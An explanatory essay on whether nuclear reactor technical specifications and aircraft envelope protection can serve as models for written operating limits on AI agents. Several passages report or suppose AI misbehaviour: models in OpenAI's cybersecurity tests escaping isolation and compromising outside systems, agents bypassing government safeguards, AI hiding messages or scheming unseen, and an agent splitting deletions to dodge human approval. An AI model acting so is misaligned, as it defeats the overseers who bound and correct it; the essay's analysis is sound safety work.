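# Nuclear operating limits and aircraft envelope protection as precedents for bounding AI systems

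## What an operating envelope is, and why it is proposed for AI

Nuclear power plants and airliners operate within written limits, and since 2024 a number of people have proposed that AI systems should too. A reactor's limits are in its licence. In an example from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors in the United States, a plant's safety analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1325 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), so 1325 psig becomes a limit in the licence. On an Airbus A320, the limit is in the flight-control software. Even if a pilot flying with the flaps up pulls the sidestick all the way back, the computers prevent the aircraft from exceeding 2.5 g, two and a half times the load of level flight, to protect the structure.

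An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which a system has been shown to be safe and is allowed to run. Its edge is usually short of the point where the machine breaks. Certification rules require an airliner's structure to carry one and a half times its limit load without failing, so an A320 at 2.6 g, just above its 2.5 g limit, would very probably survive. But nobody has shown that airliners can routinely fly at that load, so 2.6 g is outside the envelope.

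It is unclear whether anyone could write such a document for an AI system, or whether a regulator could tell a developer's sound document from one that only looks sound.

### A reactor, an aircraft and an AI agent

The most common power reactor is the pressurised-water reactor. Its fuel is uranium oxide, in ceramic pellets sealed inside thin metal tubes. Fission heats the pellets, and water pumped past the tubes carries the heat to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water to drive a turbine. A pressure of around 2250 pounds per square inch keeps the first loop of water liquid at about 300 °C. The NRC's figure of 1325 would suit a boiling-water reactor, which runs at a lower pressure. Three barriers separate the radioactive material from the public: the walls of the fuel tubes, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the coolant, and the containment building.

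To shut the reactor down, operators or automatic systems drop control rods into the core. The rods absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction within seconds. The fuel still gives off heat, at first about 6% of full power, and can melt without cooling. A safe state is one that people can put a system into and leave it in without causing harm. For a reactor, that means both shut down and cooled.

A company that wants to run a US reactor must propose technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets operating limits, required actions and tests. The governing rule is *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, usually cited as 10 CFR 50.36. The specifications derive from the plant's safety analysis, and the applicant has to give the reasons for them in summary, although the reasons do not become part of the specifications. The main categories are these:

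- Safety limits are limits on physical quantities that protect the barriers against a release of radioactivity. If the reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart without the Commission's authorisation.
- Limiting safety system settings, or trip settings, are the values at which automatic protection acts, early enough that the quantity never reaches its safety limit.
- Limiting conditions for operation (LCOs) are the lowest capability or performance of equipment with which the reactor may keep running.
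- Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show that limits and safeguards still hold.
- Design features are materials and layouts that the other categories miss and that nobody could alter without a significant effect on safety.
- Administrative controls cover management, procedures, record-keeping, review and reporting.

Further paragraphs deal with decommissioning and with how operators notify the Commission and report to it.

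LCOs are probably the least obvious of these to an outsider. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, illustrates them with emergency diesel generators. A plant might be allowed to run indefinitely with two or more available, for only seven days with one, and have to shut down within 12 hours with none. In the second and third cases, the reactor's pressure and temperature may still be normal. The envelope covers the condition of the safeguards and how long one may be unavailable, as well as the physical state of the reactor.

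Aircraft limits work differently. In fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces, which older designs did with cables and hydraulic linkages. Designers can program these computers to stop or discourage commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe range, a function called envelope protection. The A320's 2.5 g limit is a hard limit, which the pilot cannot override in normal operation. The Boeing 777 has a soft limit on bank angle. Beyond about 35 degrees the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder. Both designs act on the command after the pilot gives it and before the aircraft responds, and neither depends on knowing what the pilot intends.

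A general-purpose AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers shape its behaviour by running an optimisation procedure over huge amounts of text and other data, rather than by writing it line by line. The procedure adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are useful. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a code repository. Ordinary software around the model, called the permission layer, controls which tools, data and networks it can use. This layer sits between a command and its effect, roughly as the flight-control computers do on the A320.

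The analogy is weaker on the question of what to limit. A reactor has one job, and engineers know which few quantities threaten its barriers. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, comes with no equivalent list of variables. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on AI safety, the UK House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that frontier AI can serve many purposes, where a conventional tool performs one task, and that its full potential is still unclear.

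### Proposals to bound AI

AI agents have already exceeded limits that their developers meant to hold. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The Commons committee lists other cases in which agents accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, and says such incidents have damaged public trust.

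The idea of bounding AI is older than these incidents. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan for policymakers that starts from the risk of human extinction. In Phase 0, countries pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international bodies to keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures, and Phase 2 covers the science of building powerful AI that stays under human control. Phase 0 depends on four conditions, one of which rules out unbounded AI and another of which rules out AIs that improve other AIs.

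When ControlAI posted the plan online, one reader objected that the second of those conditions was either too unpopular to enact or too weak to be useful. ControlAI answered that the measure covers only "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write by hand. The reader then asked whether that definition covers nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, since developers obtain the weights by optimisation. Read literally, it does. Anyone who drafts an envelope will face the same problem, because a limit can look narrow until someone works out which systems meet its definition.

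Another reader worried that the developer or computing provider that has to order a shutdown may be slow to do so because it is costly for them. The reader suggested giving the kill switch to the regulator, and giving companies the right to sue if it is used needlessly. Reactor rules deal with part of this problem by specifying in advance when the operator must shut down.

*A Narrow Path* puts "metrology of intelligence", the work of measuring what AI systems can do, in Phase 2. An envelope needs that work at the start, because a limit must apply to something people can measure.

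*Bounded AI might be viable*, a 2025 post by Mateusz from the research organisation Convergence Analysis, discusses in more detail what a bound would consist of. It builds on Adam Shimi's description of the alignment problem (getting AI to act as people intend) as coping with optimisation of unknown magnitude that nobody can interrupt. Mateusz reasons that if this problem is too hard to solve in time, developers could build systems that have limited effects and that people can stop.

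In the post's deliberately loose definition, a bounded AI can have large effects only inside a chosen domain of application, where those effects obey constraints that prevent great damage. An AI is unbounded if nobody can justify an upper bound on its capabilities that would rule out a catastrophe. The word "justify" makes this a matter of evidence, as "shown" does in the definition of an operating envelope, so a system that is in fact harmless can still count as unbounded if nobody has evidence for such a bound.

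Mateusz then asks for a specification with four entries, which cover the size of the system's effects and people's ability to stop them, inside and outside the domain:

| | Bounded | Interruptible |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the domain | How large can the effects become? | How readily can people halt them? |
| Outside the domain | How large are any effects that spread beyond it? | How readily can people halt those? |

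A system is bounded if the four entries are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The entries need not be single numbers, and they depend on one another. The larger the possible effects, or the less people know about them, the stronger the assurance of interruption has to be. Effects outside the domain need tighter bounds because people have less control there, so the domain needs a boundary that effects cannot cross. Some domains are unsuitable from the start. Mateusz excludes automated research on AI alignment as a whole because the possible damage is large and people understand the field too poorly to set bounds, although subtasks that humans can check might qualify.

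The table is useful as a form to fill in, and it is probably the closest thing in these proposals to an outline of a technical specification. But it has no units and no method for filling it in. The column on interruption also depends on the assumption that harmful effects become noticeable before they become unacceptable, with enough time left to act. Reactor trip settings depend on the same assumption, but engineers calculate how fast the pressure can rise as part of the safety analysis. Mateusz concedes that a sufficiently capable AI might scheme without visible signs, for instance by reasoning in its internal numerical states or hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

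The approach depends on what the post calls the Goldilocks zone, the combinations of capabilities that are strong enough to deliver much of the benefit people want from superintelligence but too weak to cause a catastrophe. Mateusz conjectures that a usable zone exists. Two of the post's examples show how much this depends on the task. A laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates needs to understand the literature and design experiments, but it does not need skill at persuasion or the computer engineering to copy itself elsewhere. An outside party can also check each experiment before it runs. Separating the useful capabilities from the dangerous ones looks plausible in this case. For a software-engineering agent, the required capability is software engineering, and the forbidden ones include the ability to insert backdoors deliberately. It is hard to see how a developer could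 train the first without the second. Mateusz calls such a case a high-risk domain, meaning that the beneficial capabilities are hard to separate from the harmful ones.

For a coding agent, then, the bound would have to rest mostly on the system around the model. The post allows for this by distinguishing the model from the joint system (the model together with its tools, filters and monitors), whose capabilities determine the effects. But it adds the condition that the model must be too weak in some respects to get around the measures placed on it. That condition failed in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

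Some of the post's optimism came from the unevenness of AI in early 2025, when a leading model could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses optimally, and language models had changed the economy little. That evidence is now much weaker. Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own AI development, and similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. The post's better example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. It has been very useful to biologists and has no way to cause a catastrophe on its own. AlphaFold shows that narrow systems can be in the zone, but leaves open whether a general one can. Mateusz foresaw that the natural gaps in AI's abilities might close, and hoped that developers could then shape capabilities deliberately.

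### The 2026 calls to copy nuclear and aviation safety

In October 2026, the comparison with reactors reached a much larger audience. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic*. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that this method no longer works as AI becomes more capable (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). Robinson described colleagues as smart and hard-working, and blamed the rush from one launch to the next.

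The essay proposes layers of redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake cannot lead to disaster. According to the Hürriyet Daily News, in *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, Robinson named both nuclear power and aviation as models. The essay argues that AI companies do not know how to work this way, but that other people do. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage. The last assurance resembles an operating limit, but it does not specify what is measured or what value must not be exceeded, and nobody outside the company checks it.

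*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy document from November, is more specific about institutions. It has three parts. First, NIST (the US standards institute), the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define a common scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would publish them within six months. Second, federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards during development. They would deal only with national security and have no say over content moderation or business decisions. Third, AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need documented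 risk assessments and independent testing before use. Companies that knowingly conceal serious risks could face civil liability.

The framework's precedents are nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens, weapons and bank supervision, but not aviation. Its hazard scale follows the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities, each with its own safeguards, and the biosafety levels that health authorities set for laboratories. Such categories determine how much protection a facility needs, but not the pressure at which the operator must shut down or how long the plant may run with a generator out of service, which are set in technical specifications.

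Other proposals from late 2026 have a similar emphasis. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, one of the three, would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a legislative plan in November that also relies on testing and inspection. The Commons committee's list of gaps in UK regulation includes independent verification of safety claims, a power to stop, a definition of acceptable risk and enforceable containment. The last two are closer to an envelope because both would require someone to write down where the boundary is.

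California has perhaps come closest to a numerical limit. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that the state have authority to "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor by itself, and to issue emergency shutdown orders. Hashim and colleagues mention that such legislation could limit the percentage of computing power that goes to research and development. An inspector could measure whether a company had exceeded that limit. However, it would apply to the developer's research programme and would not restrict what a deployed agent may do.

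Most of these proposals call for layers of safeguards, inspectors and powers to intervene, and few call for written operating limits. The two approaches are compatible. A reactor inspector checks the plant against its technical specifications, and an examiner inside an AI company would need a similar document. A licensing regime like the one in the MONITOR Act would give that document a legal basis.

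### What a writer or judge of an envelope has to do

Leaving aside for now the objection that an AI model is too unlike a reactor for any of this to carry over, the same five steps apply to drafting an envelope and to deciding whether a developer's draft is good enough.

1. Define. The writer chooses which quantities to limit and sets the numbers, with a margin between the point where protection acts and the point where harm begins. The writer also states the domain, since a number that is safe for an agent in a test repository may be reckless for the same agent on a hospital network.
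2. Demonstrate. Before approval, the developer shows that the system will stay inside the limits. For a reactor this is the safety analysis. For AI the likely vehicle is a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting.
3. Enforce. Something other than good intentions has to hold the limit while the system runs: trip settings on a reactor, envelope protection on an aircraft, and for an agent most likely the permission layer.
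4. Respond. The envelope states in advance what people must do when the system exceeds a limit or a safeguard stops working, and how long they have to do it. It also names the safe state. For an agent halfway through changing a live database, as for a reactor, switching off may not be enough.
5. Maintain. Operators test and inspect the safeguards on a schedule, and they redo the analysis when the system or its surroundings change. Reactor designs change slowly. An AI developer may replace the model several times a year, and evidence gathered on the old model does not automatically cover the new one.

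## Choosing which quantities to limit

An engineer could measure thousands of quantities in a pressurised-water reactor, but the safety limits cover only a handful. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005), a template for one maker's reactors, groups them under two headings, one for protecting the reactor core and one for capping the pressure of the coolant system. Engineers arrive at this short list by reasoning backwards from the harm they want to prevent.

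### From a release back to a pump

In a nuclear plant, the harm to prevent is a release of radioactive material to the public, so analysts ask what could break each of the three barriers that contain the material, starting with the tubes that hold the fuel.

A fuel tube fails if it gets too hot, for instance when a film of steam forms on its surface and insulates it from the water. Whether a film forms depends mainly on the reactor's power and on the temperature, pressure and flow of the coolant, so the core limits restrict combinations of these. Pipes burst if the pressure is too high, so the other safety limit caps the pressure directly. The Westinghouse template has no safety limit for the containment. Instead, it has LCOs on the containment's leak-tightness, air locks and internal pressure.

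The analysts then work through the design-basis accidents, which the plant must be able to withstand, such as the sudden break of a large coolant pipe. They calculate how temperatures and pressures develop, assuming a certain starting power level, a certain amount of water in the emergency tanks, and that certain pumps and valves will work. These assumptions become limits on the plant because the results may no longer hold if the real plant is hotter than assumed or a pump is out for repair.

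Under the rule on *Technical specifications* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a reactor needs an LCO for every item that meets at least one of four criteria:

1. Instruments that detect a significant degradation of the coolant boundary and show it in the control room. An example is the monitor that measures water collecting in the containment sump, since a small leak may be the only early sign of the kind of slow damage that went unnoticed for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.
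2. A variable, design feature or operating restriction that an accident analysis uses as its starting point, where the accident breaches or threatens a barrier. Coolant temperature, pressure and flow at power are examples.
3. Equipment on the "primary success path", the sequence of actions that the analysis relies on to bring such an accident under control. The accumulators are an example. These are tanks of water under nitrogen pressure, which empty themselves into the reactor if a broken pipe lets the coolant pressure fall.
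4. Equipment that has proved important for protecting the public, either in the record of running plants or in a probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of many components to estimate how likely different accidents are. An example is the set of controls outside the main control room, from which operators can shut the plant down if a fire drives them out.

Criteria 2 and 3 are only as good as the analysts' choice of accidents. Criterion 4 partly remedies this because it can include a component that appears in no design-basis calculation.

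The criteria also determine which quantities to leave out. According to the NRC's *Technical Specifications* page, they date from a 1993 policy statement. The NRC's *Technical Specifications* (1995) then wrote them into the regulations but let existing licensees choose whether to adopt them. When NRC staff applied screening criteria to the standard specifications, they concluded that a significant number of limiting conditions for operation could be removed. They expected this to improve safety, partly because the document would suit operators better. Anyone who drafts limits for a new technology will be tempted to include everything measurable, but a long list makes it harder to see which entries matter.

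Operators can also look up the reasons for each limit in a companion volume called the Bases. The Union of Concerned Scientists adds that a reader can infer the relative importance of equipment by comparing LCOs. In its example, a plant needs three atmospheric dump valves, which relieve pressure in the steam pipes, but may run for up to 24 hours with all three out of service. The valves evidently matter less than the accumulators.

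The criteria suit some designs better than others. When the NRC proposed new licensing rules, Part 53, it explained that the existing requirements had been developed mainly for water-cooled reactors. Some newer designs dissolve the fuel in molten salt at low pressure, so they have little that corresponds to fuel tubes or a coolant pressure boundary. For plants licensed under Part 53, the equivalent rule is 10 CFR 53.710, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*.

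The July 2026 text of 53.710 omits the four criteria. Every item that the applicant has classified as safety-related must have an LCO and surveillance requirements, so the applicant makes the decisive choice earlier, when it classifies the equipment. The rule replaces the older categories of safety limit and trip setting with operating limits for the facility, tied to the safety functions that the plant must perform. Equipment that is significant for safety but not "safety-related" comes under separate control measures, which require the operator, among other things, to identify who has the authority to change the plant's configuration.

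Part 53 also requires a limit on the inventory of radioactive material in the reactor and its supporting systems if a design-basis accident could release too much of it. Unlike a limit on temperature, this restricts how much material there is to release, whatever goes wrong.

### How an aircraft's envelope is drawn

Part of an airliner's envelope fits on one diagram, with airspeed along the bottom and load factor up the side. Load factor, n, is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in level flight and rises when the pilot pulls up or turns steeply.

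The left-hand edge of the diagram comes from the stall. A wing's lift grows with its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, until at some critical angle the air stops following the upper surface and lift falls away. Lift also grows with the square of speed. If an aircraft stalls in level flight at speed Vs, the largest load factor it can reach at speed V is therefore about

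n = (V / Vs)²

The edges of the flight envelope correspond to different dangers. An airliner that stalls at 140 knots can reach 2 g at about 198 knots and 2.5 g at about 221. Below 221 knots the wing stalls before the pilot can overload it. Above that speed the wing can produce more force than certification rules require the structure to carry, so the top edge is flat at 2.5 g. The right-hand edge is the design dive speed, the highest speed the structure is designed for. One danger beyond it is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear a wing off. The bottom edge, at −1 g over most of the speed range, covers manoeuvres that push the aircraft downwards.

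The stall also shows why the choice of quantity matters. The critical angle of attack changes much less with weight and manoeuvre than the stalling speed pilots are used to thinking of. In a level turn with 60 degrees of bank, for example, the load factor is 2 and the stalling speed is 41% higher than in straight flight. The A320's flight-control computers limit angle of attack directly, which small vanes on the fuselage measure.

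The diagram is for the aircraft's designers, and airlines are expected to use only part of it. The flight manual, which the regulator approves, sets a maximum operating speed well below the design dive speed. Test pilots fly faster than that maximum to show that a crew who exceed it by accident can recover. An airline then sets its own limits, which may be tighter than the certified ones but not looser. It may set a lower crosswind limit for inexperienced first officers, or require crews to abandon a landing if the aircraft is not at the right speed and rate of descent by 1,000 feet. The airline knows things the manufacturer could not have known, such as its crews' experience and the airports they use. A company that deploys an AI agent has a similar relationship to the model's developer.

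### What makes a quantity usable

Coolant pressure and angle of attack share three properties. Instruments can measure them in time to act. Engineers understand how values outside the limits can cause harm. The operator or an automatic system can bring them back within bounds.

Some important quantities are hard to limit because operators cannot measure or control them. The temperature at the centre of a fuel pellet directly affects whether the fuel melts, but a power reactor has no thermometer in each pellet, so engineers limit power and coolant conditions and calculate the temperature from those. Pilots can measure a crosswind strong enough to push an aircraft off the runway, but they cannot reduce it. Airlines can still set a crosswind limit because crews can control their exposure to the wind by landing somewhere else.

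### Chernobyl's reactivity margin

On 26 April 1986, Unit 4 at Chernobyl was destroyed during a test of whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it ran down. The operators had a written limit on a quantity called the operating reactivity margin. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) gives the fullest account of it. In that report, safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their earlier findings and reprinted a Soviet commission's report.

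Reactivity measures the tendency of a chain reaction to grow. The margin was the reactivity that withdrawing every control rod would add, expressed as a number of standard rods. A margin of 30 meant, roughly, that the equivalent of 30 rods was still in the core holding the reaction down. After a cut in power, xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, so operators withdraw rods to compensate, and the margin falls.

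The plant's procedures required the chief engineer's authorisation to run with a margin below 26 rods, and required immediate shutdown at 15. The operators began reducing power early on 25 April with a margin of 31. By 07:10 the calculated margin was 13.2, below the shutdown limit, but the reactor kept running. The margin later recovered to 26, then fell again during the night. About a minute before the power surge it was 8. Engineers at another plant calculated that last figure afterwards from a magnetic tape, and nobody in the control room saw it at the time.

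No instrument measured the margin. An operator could read the positions of partly inserted rods, correct them and add them up, or use a computer about 50 metres from the control console. The computer took 10 to 15 minutes to process some 4,000 inputs, and its result could be wrong. On the morning of 25 April, the shift logged that the program was leaving out 12 automatic control rods, and the procedures did not cover that case. Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, argued in Nuclear Engineering International that the margin had been at least 15 with those rods counted. The margin was of little use to the night shift as a limit, since people could still dispute its value years later with all the records available.

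The operators also misunderstood what the limit was for. The core was 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, and the reaction in one part was only loosely connected to the reaction in another. The staff believed the margin existed to give them enough rods to keep the power evenly spread. Dyatlov wrote that staff at Chernobyl and other plants of the same type read the 26-rod and 15-rod rules this way. It was a reasonable reading of the procedures, which left the margin off their list of important operating parameters.

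The margin mattered for two more serious reasons. In this type of reactor, boiling can speed up the chain reaction, and the effect grows stronger as operators withdraw rods. The second reason was a defect in the rods. Most of them had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully withdrawn, there were 1.25 metres of water below the graphite. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorber arrived. With enough rods fully withdrawn, pressing the emergency shutdown button could therefore cause a power surge.

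Designers knew about this from tests in late 1983, including tests on Unit 4. They told the plants they intended to restrict how many rods operators could withdraw completely, but never did. According to the commission, they did not tell operating staff how a low margin could affect the emergency shutdown system.

Even a well-informed operator would have found the limit hard to obey safely. The rules required a shutdown at 15 rods, but by then shutting down had become dangerous. The commission described how a reactor could start within the rules, at full power with 26 rods, then automatically drop to low power and fall below 15 rods about an hour later. Any attempt to shut it down from there could have led to the same accident. The count was also a poor measure of the danger, because many arrangements of rods could provide 15 rods' worth of margin, and some gave little protection. The IAEA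 advisers came to question the concept itself.

The reactor's power would have been a better quantity to limit. Instruments tracked it continuously, operators routinely controlled it, and low power made the instability worse. The test was supposed to run at 700 megawatts of heat but began at 200. The advisers reported in 1986 that the rules forbade sustained operation below 700 megawatts. In 1992 they corrected this, saying that no such rule had existed, although they thought it should have.

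After the accident, Soviet authorities raised the shutdown limit to 30 rods, shortened the interval between calculations to five minutes and displayed the margin in the control room. They also moved the rods' upper stops so that most rods always stayed at least 1.2 metres inside the core. This mechanically enforced part of what the written limit had relied on operators to do.

### Candidates for an AI system

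A developer who wants to bound an AI agent could limit its inputs and working environment, its permissions and resources, the capabilities it shows in tests, or its effects on the world. None of these meets all three conditions as well as coolant pressure does.

| Quantity | Measurable in time? | Causally tied to harm? | Controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and setting | The setting, yes; the inputs, only in part | Loosely | The setting, yes; the inputs, only in part |
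| Permissions and resources | Yes, if every action passes through the permission layer | They cap the harm, sometimes at a high level | Yes |
| Measured capabilities | Before release, and at intervals afterwards | Closely for some harms, such as cyberattacks | By retraining, restricting or withholding the model |
| Effects in the world | Often only afterwards | Directly | While someone can still stop or reverse them |

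Limits on inputs and setting have the longest history. The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it covers conditions such as weather, road type and speed. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea for machine-learning components in aircraft. It starts from the envelope of the whole aircraft and allocates part of it to each component. It groups the parameters into those describing the environment, the aircraft's own operation, and the health of its systems. Including system health makes the domain more like an LCO, because a component may be fit for use only while a particular sensor works.

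Kaakai and colleagues give an example of how a domain can go wrong. Suppose a component is meant for take-off, at up to Mach 0.4 and at altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. There is too little take-off data from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the machine-learning model to sea level and above. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so either the designers meant to exclude them, or they missed a requirement and will discover the omission in service. The paper also defines a category called "novelty" for conditions that a check against the written domain would not catch, because they fall outside the domain only if one more parameter is added to it.

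It is harder to identify the parameters for a general-purpose agent. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an agent retrieves some of its inputs while it runs, so a tester can fix the scenario and the available tools but not everything the agent will read. Checking the format of these inputs does not help much, because an ordinary-looking document can contain malicious instructions that the model follows. Similar inputs can also lead to very different outcomes. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, an agent proposes two reassignments of military units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other removes the unit screening the main force an hour before that force is committed. A tester who sorts cases by type would put both under "unit reassignment" and might examine only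 the harmless one.

Permissions do better on measurement and control, because the permission layer handles each tool call before it takes effect and can count calls, spending and computing time. Their causal tie to harm is weaker, since the same permission to edit a database lets an agent correct an address or corrupt every record. Like the inventory limit in Part 53, permissions restrict how much can go wrong. An agent without credentials for the payment system cannot send money through it unless it finds another way in. That exception matters, because models in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got around the controls meant to isolate them. Richard and colleagues also warn that the list of tools may grow after approval, when a running system adds tools or agents.

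Capability scores share a weakness with Chernobyl's margin. Evaluators calculate them at intervals, away from the running system, and a score may no longer describe the agent by the time anyone acts on it. Developers cannot read a model's capabilities from its internal workings, so they test it on selected inputs. Richard and colleagues observe that some capabilities and failures may appear only after deployment. An agent that keeps a memory can also change from week to week without a new software version. An operator also cannot turn down one capability during a task the way a reactor operator turns down power.

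Capabilities still belong in an envelope, for the reason behind Criterion 2. A developer's safety argument may depend on the model being unable to defeat the permission layer. That inability is then an initial condition of the analysis, which no longer applies to the system if a later test shows that the model can defeat the layer. Unlike limits that govern what the system does from minute to minute, a capability limit like this determines whether it may run at all.

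Effects are closest to what people care about, but a count of deleted records is usually available only after the deletion. Software can sometimes measure an effect in advance. Many databases, for example, can report how many records a command would delete before anyone commits the change, and a limit on that number satisfies all three conditions. It is much harder to measure in advance how an agent's advice will affect the person who reads it.

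It is probably better to work backwards from the harm, as reactor analysts do, than to choose one of the four kinds in advance. For an agent that maintains customer records, the harm might be their permanent loss, and the barriers might be a person's approval for large deletions and a backup copy. The agent could avoid the approval step by splitting one large deletion into hundreds of small ones, so the envelope needs a limit on total deletions per day as well as on each command. The backup is a Criterion 3 item because it is the equipment used to recover if approval fails. The agent should therefore run only while there is a recent backup that someone has shown can be restored. This limit is easy to measure and control, and it does not depend on understanding the model.

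### Domains from data and mission envelopes

If experts cannot list the safe conditions, recorded data might supply them. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, developed a method for this at the German Aerospace Center. It treats each recorded operating condition as a point in a space with one axis per parameter. Every recorded point i gives any new condition x a score αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the recorded point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines the scores as

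α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

and counts x as inside the domain if α(x) reaches a threshold. If two recorded points give scores of 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest give 0, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.8. The developers set the threshold from data they have held back, according to how often they are willing to exclude a valid condition by mistake. If they also have examples of conditions that must stay outside, the method shrinks the influence of nearby points until those examples score low enough.

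Christensen and colleagues tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, for which they already knew the correct domain. They used 622,110 recorded conditions for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method admitted were inside the known domain. But with the threshold set to allow 10% mistaken exclusions, it admitted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded conditions did not cover large parts of the domain. The researchers also compared the method with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data. On test points from a region that they had deliberately left out, the hull wrongly admitted 55% and the method 4%. When examples from that region were marked as forbidden, the method's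 error fell to about 0.5%.

Christensen and colleagues are explicit that the resulting domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The domain includes any unsafe condition in the records and leaves out safe ones that never occurred. By the Soviet commission's count, Chernobyl ran for more than six hours below 15 rods on 25 April without an accident. A domain drawn from that morning's records would have included this condition unless an expert had marked it as unsafe. Christensen and colleagues therefore offer the method as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside expert judgement. The method also needs numerical axes, and it is not obvious what these would be for a general-purpose agent that reads web pages and writes software. Even with five axes, the method's results were sensitive to its settings in a sparsely sampled test.

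Richard and colleagues instead start with the agent's job. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that the evidence does not support broad claims about how a military agent will behave. They think narrower claims may be possible as methods mature. One example is a "bounded mission envelope", under which people trust the agent only for a stated role, such as advising or planning, in a stated context. Testers would define the operational space, sample scenarios from it in a structured way, and claim to have covered only that space. This follows the practice in automated driving.

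The paper gives two reasons why the practice may not transfer. First, developers of a self-driving car can specify weather, road classes and speeds fairly well in advance, but military operations are hard to describe that way. Second, an opponent may well study a military agent's operational design domain and look for its limits, which is not a concern with hazards like snow. Richard and colleagues leave generating test scenarios for such a setting to future work.

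They are more confident about rules that software can check just before a model's output becomes an action, such as a requirement for prior authorisation of certain kinds of action. They would reserve formal proofs for properties of the envelope, because a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague to be formally proved. The paper does not list variables and limits for any particular agent, and it leaves the question of acceptable risk to the authority that decides whether to field the system.

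## Setting the numbers and the margins

Once engineers know which quantities to limit, they must decide at what value protection should act. If a reactor's pressure trip setting is too close to the safety limit, an inaccurate sensor could let the pressure exceed that limit. If the setting is too close to the normal operating pressure, harmless fluctuations will shut the plant down.

### From normal pressure to the safety limit

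Westinghouse plants normally run at a coolant pressure of about 2235 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure (psig), and their designers sized the vessel and pipes for 2485 psig. The 2021 edition of the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for these plants lists a reactor trip at 2385 psig and a safety limit of 2735 psig. Both numbers are in brackets because each plant substitutes its own.

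| Pressure (psig) | What it is | What the gap above it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 2235 | Normal operation | 150 psi for routine swings, which sprays and relief valves correct |
| 2385 | Trip setting | 100 psi for instrument error, and for the rise that continues while the control rods fall |
| 2485 | Design pressure, at which the safety valves open | 250 psi for the peak of a severe disturbance while the valves discharge |
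| 2735 | Safety limit | Distance to actual failure |

The relief valves open at about 2335 psig, so a pressure rise they can handle never reaches the trip setting. The safety limit comes from an engineering code that lets the pressure rise 10% above the design value during a temporary disturbance. The design value is 2500 psi absolute, so the limit is 2750 psi absolute, or 2735 psig. Before a reactor first runs, its builders test the system at about 3107 psig, so the pipes would very probably hold somewhat beyond the safety limit.

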